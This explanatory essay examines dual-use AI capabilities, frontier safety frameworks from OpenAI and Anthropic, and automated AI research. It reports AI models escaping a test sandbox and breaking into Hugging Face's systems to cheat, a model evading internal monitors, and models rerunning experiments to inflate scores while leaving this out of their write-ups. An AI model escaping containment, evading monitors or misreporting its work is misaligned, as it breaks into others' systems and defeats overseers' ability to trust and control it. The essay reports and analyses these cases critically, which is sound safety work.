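# When a Dangerous AI Capability Is Also an Economic Goal

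## How can one AI capability be both a danger and an economic goal?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities of its AI models could lead to catastrophe, and what the company will do when a model acquires one. It defines catastrophe as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI most closely watches three kinds of ability, which it calls Tracked Categories, and its description of each includes both a benefit and a danger. Biological and chemical capabilities can bring "discoveries and cures" but can also lower the barriers to making and using biological or chemical weapons. Cybersecurity capabilities help protect vulnerable systems but also create new risks of large-scale attack. AI self-improvement capabilities, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, could help by "unlocking helpful capabilities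 faster" but could also create "new challenges for human control of AI systems".

A dual-use capability serves both valued civilian purposes and seriously harmful ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI called the three categories on its danger list "dual-use" and said it expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from abilities in those categories. The difficulty arises when a company is spending heavily to build such an ability, or a government has adopted it as a target, because progress toward the goal also brings the danger closer.

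### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government says new safeguards or limits are needed. OpenAI sets two for each capability category, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards working before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

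An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y, or stop until Y is in place". For example, if a model can give real help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI will not release it until strong safeguards against misuse are in place. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. If-then commitments are appealing because people who disagree about whether or when a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

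OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which AI capabilities to track, and none of them concerns how useful the capability is. The harm a capability could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Other companies have written similar documents, which the research organisation METR first proposed. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the earliest to September 2023, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined them later, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Most of the twelve describe capability thresholds, tests to detect them, protection against theft of the model, limits on its use, and some form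 of oversight. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The three most common dangers are weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, though only six of the twelve policies include automated research. The documents were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate one to meet Californian and European rules, still based on the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

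OpenAI now sells a model that it rates High or Critical in every category of dangerous capability it tracks. It rated its earlier GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously offered to the public was rated High in self-improvement.

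The term "dual-use" applies to all three ratings, but benefit and harm are connected differently in each, and that difference largely determines what people can do about the harm.

### Help with weapons: the harm is a small part of the whole

OpenAI defines its biological and chemical category broadly, as the ability to accelerate research and widen access to it, including through expert advice and help with laboratory work. Nearly all of this is welcome. The thresholds cover only a narrow part of it, the making of biological and chemical threats. A developer can try to train a model to refuse requests for that part and answer the rest. If the model tells the two apart well, few chemists or doctors will notice the refusals.

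The physical world supplies a second line of defence. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, points out that a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practised hands. In one study it cites, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people could complete the several stages of actual work. A good written protocol is some distance from a pathogen, and in that distance a government can act, for instance by having companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. (The American screening framework dates from 2023. Its update was due in August 2025 and remains unfinished.)

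These findings are reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but much less informative about experts with good laboratories or about later models. CSIS also describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. The researchers were specialists with specially tuned models and extensive screening, so the result does not show that a beginner could make a weapon. It does suggest that the physical barrier protects best against the least capable people.

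The harmful part of a capability is also not entirely separate from the useful part. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety report for a model built for the life sciences, lists tests of useful skill in medicinal chemistry and genomics, followed by tests for biological danger. One of the danger tests is a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells, which a vaccine researcher might want for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's safeguards for the model include "trust-based access", so the company does not rely only on sorting good questions from bad ones. Sorting still provides much of the protection, and it places only a modest burden on legitimate users.

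### Software flaws: attacker and defender want the same thing

Cybersecurity has no narrow dangerous skill that can be separated from the useful ones. Repairing an unknown flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first, and a working demonstration of the attack is often the best proof that the flaw matters. OpenAI's definition of the cybersecurity category covers tools and operations for both "cyberdefense and cyberoffense", and the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the same advances can strengthen defences and enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

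There is evidence that AI hacking skill is both useful and dangerous. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking skill, its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events of the intrusion in hours instead of days.

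A model that refused to look for security flaws would be safer but close to useless to the people who defend hospitals and banks. Controls therefore have to depend on who is asking and who gets access first, rather than on the act itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. CSIS argues that policy should instead avoid restricting these models too heavily and focus on getting them to defenders before attackers have them. That advice is sensible if defenders can fix flaws as fast as the models find them, but otherwise early access mostly leaves defenders with a longer list of unfixed flaws.

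No malicious user was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The models broke in while pursuing a test score, so checking who the customer was would not have helped. OpenAI's rules already account for this risk by requiring, at the High level for cybersecurity, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse by outsiders.

### Automated AI research: success is the hazard

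Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work of building better AI systems. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors with little or no human work. OpenAI tracks this capability as a danger and also pursues an automated AI researcher as a stated company goal.

OpenAI defines the category as the ability "to accelerate AI research", including work on the system's own abilities. The definition doesn't mention weapons or attackers. OpenAI warns that a large acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight practices can identify and deal with them, and that in the worst case, humans could lose control of the system. The same acceleration could also bring helpful capabilities sooner, which is the benefit OpenAI describes.

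Faster research could do damage even if every project succeeds and nobody misuses anything. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 20 weeks, and its safety team needs six weeks to test each one. The team keeps up easily. If research then becomes five times faster, which is the factor in OpenAI's definition of Critical, while testing takes as long as before, a new generation arrives every four weeks. In a year the company builds thirteen generations and the team finishes testing eight, leaving the newest and most capable ones untested.

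An AI that can do AI research can presumably do safety research too, so testing should speed up as well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards grow along with the abilities they guard against. If safety research followed the same pattern, the safety team would be in a position like that of defenders in cybersecurity. Whether this works depends on whether oversight gains as much from automation as research does, and whether people can trust the AI systems that do the overseeing. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better behaved than its predecessor, but also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and sometimes able to evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. Monitoring also competes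 with research for computing power, and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the amount the monitored model uses.

Even on a hopeful view of that question, automated research is the hardest of these abilities to govern, because the usual safeguards are hard to apply to it. A company can refuse a request for help with a pathogen, and it can check the identity of a customer who wants to find software flaws. But a request to make a training run more efficient is ordinary engineering, and the most important customer is the company itself, working on its own computers before any release. OpenAI's table of safeguards reflects this. At the High level, it lists protection against misuse and security controls for biology, but only security controls for self-improvement. Those controls guard against theft but don't slow the company's own use of the model. OpenAI did take further steps with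 GPT-6.2 Astra, including closer monitoring and checks on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Mowshowitz grants that these "are not nothing" but doubts they would be enough if it mattered most.

The risk from automated research is also harder to measure. CSIS recommends judging a dangerous capability by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. This requires identifying the harmful outcome, the actor, and the obstacle the model removes. The method works fairly well for a novice trying to make a virus. With automated research, however, the outcome is whatever the next few generations of models will be able to do, and OpenAI itself calls the acceleration "hard-to-track" and its consequences hard to predict.

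Honest users lose little when an AI refuses to help with weapons, but defenders lose a good deal when it restricts the search for software flaws. Limiting the pace of AI research reduces the benefit in direct proportion, because the pace is the benefit, and the company that would have to impose the limit would bear the loss.

The danger may well lie in losing control of fast research. If so, fast research under firm control would be harmless, and the benefit might be separable from the danger. But before relying on that control, someone would have to show that it stayed firm at the new speed.

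### Thresholds, governments and promises

The overlap causes problems in three places, one of which is setting and measuring thresholds. A threshold for dangerous capability in AI research will also mark commercial success, so the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have reason to tell investors that it has and to say in the safety report that it hasn't. It is also unclear whether a capability's benefits should count in setting the threshold, or only in deciding what to do about a model that has crossed it.

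Governments face a version of the same problem, but with more policy tools. A state can fund a technology, set targets for its adoption and restrict its export in the same year, sometimes through the same ministry. Wanting the technology to succeed can affect whether the state's restrictions hold. Governments faced similar conflicts before AI, over supercomputers, encryption, satellites and nuclear enrichment, and those cases show which controls held and which failed.

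The last difficulty is that a company's promise to stop is hardest to keep when the capability that triggers it is one the company has been working toward. Such if-then commitments are easier to make while the trigger is remote and unwelcome. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it released the model with stronger safeguards. That pause concerned an ability to attack computers, which OpenAI can try to restrict while it sells the rest of the model. At the Critical level for self-improvement, the same promise would require the company to halt development just when its research had begun to run by itself.

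## Why is automated AI research both sought and feared?

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Today's AI models can't do everything that AI companies' researchers do, but they already do part of the work of building their successors.

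*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of AI research, drawing on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and academics. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build the datasets and practice environments that models learn from. AI has helped most with the engineering so far. An employee of one leading company said at the workshop that he was using internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

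### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers, often before the public can use it. The model writes code for experiments, keeps them running and helps analyse the results. The researchers run more experiments, find more improvements and use the best ones in the next training run. The resulting model can do work its predecessor couldn't, so the next round starts with more of the labour automated.

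How much faster each round becomes depends heavily on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days would then take 28, with 20 of those days spent on the unchanged work. That is about 3.6 times faster, and even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

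The slow part of AI research depends largely on computing power. Experiments need chips no matter how quickly someone writes the code, and large training runs take time even when they are well planned. Human judgement is another limit, because people still decide which results are reliable enough to justify an expensive run. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use among its own researchers, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. It also expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

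Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) infers from these limits that if AI assistance doubles the overall pace of progress, it must have made the research work itself far more than twice as fast.

### Speed as benefit and as danger

OpenAI gives several reasons for wanting AI to speed up AI research. Automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, so that people worldwide could benefit from it. It could also help to align AI systems, protect critical infrastructure, and defend against dangerous AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). In January, OpenAI (2026) had also argued for using AI in science more broadly, because discoveries are getting more expensive. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as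 it did in the early 1970s. If each new insight needs more people than the last, a large supply of artificial researchers would be very valuable.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* says the first company to automate AI research would also gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, and that this prospect gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

Removing people from AI research also makes it more dangerous. Toner and colleagues argue that if AI systems did most of the research, people would probably understand less of the work, and competition would leave them less time to read it. A system with unintended goals might even steer the research toward them. Faster progress would also give executives, legislators and the public less time to notice new abilities and respond. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's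 AI testing body, extends OpenAI's worry about outpaced safeguards to abilities useful for cyberattacks and biological misuse.

Automated AI research could also concentrate power dangerously. If research speeds up inside a company, the gap between its internal models and the ones it sells may widen. The company could then use systems that outsiders had never seen, while those outsiders tried to manage the risks. Toner and colleagues think a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

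Almost all of the promised benefits and feared dangers depend on speed. If running a model costs half as much, a hospital can do twice as much with it on the same budget, and an attacker can run twice as many copies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pairs gains in science and healthcare with the danger of losing control, much as OpenAI does. Someone who doubts that automation will speed up AI development much has good reason to discount the dangers, but should also discount the benefits. Loss of oversight is a partial exception because it comes from handing over the work and could happen at today's pace, though companies hand over the work largely to save time.

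### How far the work has gone

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. Until June, agents across the research organisation worked fewer hours than people. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, these figures had reached 5.7 agent workdays and $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).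 These figures fit Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

These figures measure activity, which doesn't translate directly into discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times the agent hours need not mean 3.1 times the science. Agents can spend hours on a dead end. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so that number doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents.

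Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimated in November that agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Performance varies widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

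Part of the rise may come from changes in how researchers use the models rather than from better models. The mix of tasks changed over those months, and people who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of that work. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded for its September figures, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Still, a doubling in seven months is large, and better delegation is one way automation speeds up research.

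Human help mostly explains how an "intern" can handle tasks of several days when the success rate on tasks of less than a day is only 35%. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. An intern that needs this help can be very useful, but supervisors' time limits how many a company can use.

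Agents have contributed less to choosing ideas. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. METR estimated that models at Anthropic, a rival company, were improving at about 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance.

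### A test of invention

A model that can finish a task defined by a researcher may still be unable to invent a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent human discovery, a technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave the problem to two models that had never seen the paper on that technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to run the whole project, from the first idea to the decision to stop.

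Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that remaining gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

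Both models also oversold their work. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look better, and the transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but dropped it after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

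The test covers a single invention, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch set them against a published success, while many human projects fail unnoticed. Human researchers with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might well have failed too. But the result agrees with the complaints about judgement inside OpenAI, and with AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies. Most earlier tests had used narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and agents look best on those.

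AI can help build better AI even if it is weak at invention. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concedes in his newsletter, Import AI, that there is little evidence of AI producing major new scientific insights, but he argues that automating the engineering alone would produce faster companies that need less labour. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models of a year earlier would have.

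### Can the same machines produce the safety?

OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will speed up safety work along with other research. The hope has some basis, since a lot of safety work consists of writing tests, running experiments and finding faults, and agents are improving at all three.

The models' conduct in Epoch's test is a reason for doubt. Owen and Bye caught the inflated results because the task had a clear score and a known human result to compare with, and they still had to check every submission. Safety research often has neither a clear score nor a human result for comparison. Suppose an automated researcher reports that the next model is trustworthy. Rerunning the test wouldn't show whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. People would have to examine the work closely, and automation wouldn't speed up that part of the project.

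Safety research would also compete with other research for agents and chips, as monitoring already does, and rivalry between companies favours the other research. OpenAI itself says that it cannot assume safety will keep up, that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Automated safety research is probably worth pursuing whichever view one takes, but at present it is a weak reason for going faster.

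### Whether the loop runs away

A feedback loop can speed up research without causing an explosion. An explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one quicker, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition using *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last without new chips. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

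Epoch AI had looked at this condition and judged a runaway about as likely as not if research effort were the only thing that mattered. But Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that researchers also need computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input soon limits progress, however plentiful the other is. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If research effort and computing power were related in the same way, Epoch says, the runaway would die out before software had become ten times as efficient.

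Epoch puts recent software progress at three- to fourfold a year, so even a tenfold gain would equal about two years of progress. If automation squeezed most of that gain into a few months and then stalled, a safety team would have only those months to deal with about two years of new abilities. The sceptical case on computing power is therefore a reason to doubt unlimited growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt a dangerous burst.

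Epoch admits nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. Two of its researchers, Ho and Whitfill, later wrote that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments. Epoch also pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of research for decades, with better software and lately with AI, but had seen only modest gains. METR's estimate has made that argument weaker than it was in 2025.

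Other sceptics distrust the people making the claims. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's study, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to go public. An AI company on the verge of self-improvement is an attractive investment. This is a fair reason to want independent data, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong. OpenAI's reports contain enough embarrassing figures to suggest that they aren't only advertising.

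Better data might not end the disagreement. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very high levels of automation or slower progress and an early plateau. The two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can reconcile the same new evidence with its own view. Participants broadly agreed, however, that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for.

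### Where the economic value lies

The claim that automated research would bring enormous benefits is also disputed. In the same 2025 essay, Epoch argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and fairly little from automating research and development (R&D).

Between 1988 and 2022, output per unit of labour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Epoch attributes only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth, to R&D, half of it from private spending and half from public. Investment in equipment and other capital accounted for about half of the growth, and better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the remainder.

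Epoch also estimates that a 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. If those ratios held for large changes, using AI to double the economy's effective labour would raise output by about 50%, while using it to double R&D would raise output by about 9%. Companies that do R&D also fail to capture most of its value, because others copy or build on the results, so they have less reason to buy AI for it.

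People who expect more from research include the heads of the leading AI companies. Epoch cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has five main hopes for AI, three of them about research, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who talks of curing all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread through the whole economy, but thinks its effect on science may surpass everything else. The best economic argument for this view is that statistics miss much of what research contributes because its benefits spread so widely. Epoch addresses this argument by making a much more generous assumption, that research drives all the productivity growth that labour and capital don't explain. On that assumption, doubling R&D would raise output by about 23%, still less than half the effect of doubling labour.

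Epoch also expects AI to automate much ordinary work before it can take over research completely, because research requires so many different skills. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. This argument is less convincing for AI research, nearly all of which happens on a computer. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues instead that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research first, and sees little point yet in automating other jobs except to earn or raise money. OpenAI's goals and spending fit that description well.

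Even if Epoch is right about the economy, it could be wrong about what companies will do. Most of the benefits of R&D go to people outside the company that does it, but an AI company that improves its own models can use them before anyone else. For society, the larger gain may come later, when millions of workplaces use good models for ordinary jobs.

Those workplaces need better models too, so the public would lose something if AI research slowed. Epoch thinks models will improve mainly through more computing power, though it accepts that fully automated R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If Epoch is right about the main source of progress, the public could get much of the benefit without a company ever removing people from its research. The company would have more to lose than the public from keeping them there, because its lead depends on speed.

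## Where have AI companies drawn the line on automated research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how far AI research can be automated before stronger safeguards are needed. They use two kinds of measure. One is the human work AI could take over, such as the job of a junior researcher or of a whole research staff. The other is how fast AI models improve. Although jobs are easier to picture, speed relates more directly to the companies' main worry that new abilities will arrive faster than people can test and control them.

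### Anthropic's present threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses two measures of automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

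Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

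The threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess and better suited to what AI can do today, and thinks speeding it up could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

### What doubling the pace involves

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, the computing power used for training triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Such gains multiply, so two ordinary years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means getting that 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 ordinary years of progress.

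Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and its example can be extended to show how large the difference might be. AI can write code much sooner than it can build data centres, so computing power might still only triple. Algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold to reach the total gain of 81-fold (3 × 27 = 81). That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic research would have to go three times as fast to double progress overall.

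If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, tripling the speed of research takes more than three times the labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply effective labour by nine. With an elasticity of 0.7, the figure Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, the multiple is about 26.

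These figures are illustrations, and nobody has good values for the inputs. AI might make experiments cheaper, which would lower both figures, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would raise them. But on any plausible values, researchers could become several times as productive while their company remained well short of a doubling. Large gains from AI reported in a staff survey therefore don't show that Anthropic has crossed the line.

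### How Anthropic's line moved

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for AI research. In October 2024 the company reduced that threshold to a checkpoint and added a threshold for AI research, which it has rewritten several times since.

| Version | What Anthropic would count as crossing | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
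| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Lower threshold: AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Upper threshold: one year brings two years' progress at the 2018–2024 average | 2.1 split one threshold into two; 2.2 left both in place |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Removed the lower threshold |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI could replace all research staff, or progress is double what Anthropic would expect without AI | Added a way to cross; changed the baseline |
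| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate without AI, and further acceleration must be likely | Raised the line |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the numbers behind the upper threshold. Anthropic estimated that each year between 2018 and 2024, computing power for leading models grew 4.2-fold, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training added another factor of three. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. Two years' progress in one would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The only substantive change in version 2.2 was that Anthropic no longer required its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, partly because it expected the danger at the lower threshold to come from sabotage by the AI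 itself.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer mentions an entry-level researcher.

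Anthropic still guards against the danger it associated with that level. The lower threshold had required it to argue that models with bad goals would not do serious harm, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems that are in a position to commit sabotage. That threshold depends on how much the company relies on its models and what they can access, which is arguably a better guide to sabotage risk than whether they can do a junior researcher's job. Still, Anthropic changed the line and did not just clarify it. The entry-level researcher was the only threshold for automated research that models were close to reaching, and after February the next one was a doubling in the pace of all AI progress.

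Anthropic presented version 3.1 as a clarification. Readers had asked whether AI would have to double the rate of progress or only researchers' productivity, and the company answered that it meant the rate of progress. "Clarification" is a fair description on this point, because the 35-fold calculation from 2025 was already about progress.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 average to the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. Suppose extra chips and staff had already raised progress to 1.5 times the old average. To meet the threshold, AI would have to raise it to 2 times that average under version 3.0, but to 3 times under version 3.1. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other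 than AI had caused that year's speed-up. In the policy's change log, Anthropic acknowledges that version 3.1 involved "some substantive changes", though it calls the updates minor on its policy page.

The new baseline makes sense because the danger lies in AI speeding up AI research, and a company could have met the old definition just by buying a lot of chips. But the new baseline is harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. The old one was a published average that anyone could compare progress with.

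The April wording also worked in the opposite direction. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its former best, and AI had brought it back up to that best, AI would have doubled the pace and Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed. Version 3.4 rules this out by requiring progress to be double both baselines. Anthropic also changed the condition about further acceleration from something that "could" follow to something that "seems likely". Any acceleration that meets the July definition would also have met the April one, but not vice versa, so the July revision raised the threshold.

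Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it says has "proven difficult to operationalize". If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue without accelerating. This reasoning is sound if the worry is speed, since a safety team would have as much time as before. It is less convincing if the worry is that people will stop understanding the research, because AI would be doing a large part of the work whether or not progress sped up.

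The change from "could" to "seems likely" also makes the definition depend on a disputed theory. People who expect an intelligence explosion disagree with people who expect a plateau about whether doubled progress leads to still faster progress, so two companies with identical data could reach opposite conclusions about the same threshold.

The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which had to assess the company's models against the new wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that wording "harder to parse but fine". His broader complaint is that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their definitions miss.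 Despite the higher threshold, Anthropic announced in November that it had met it, based on expected progress.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI still has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By the time a model reaches High, the company wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research and security that it will need for Critical.

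OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

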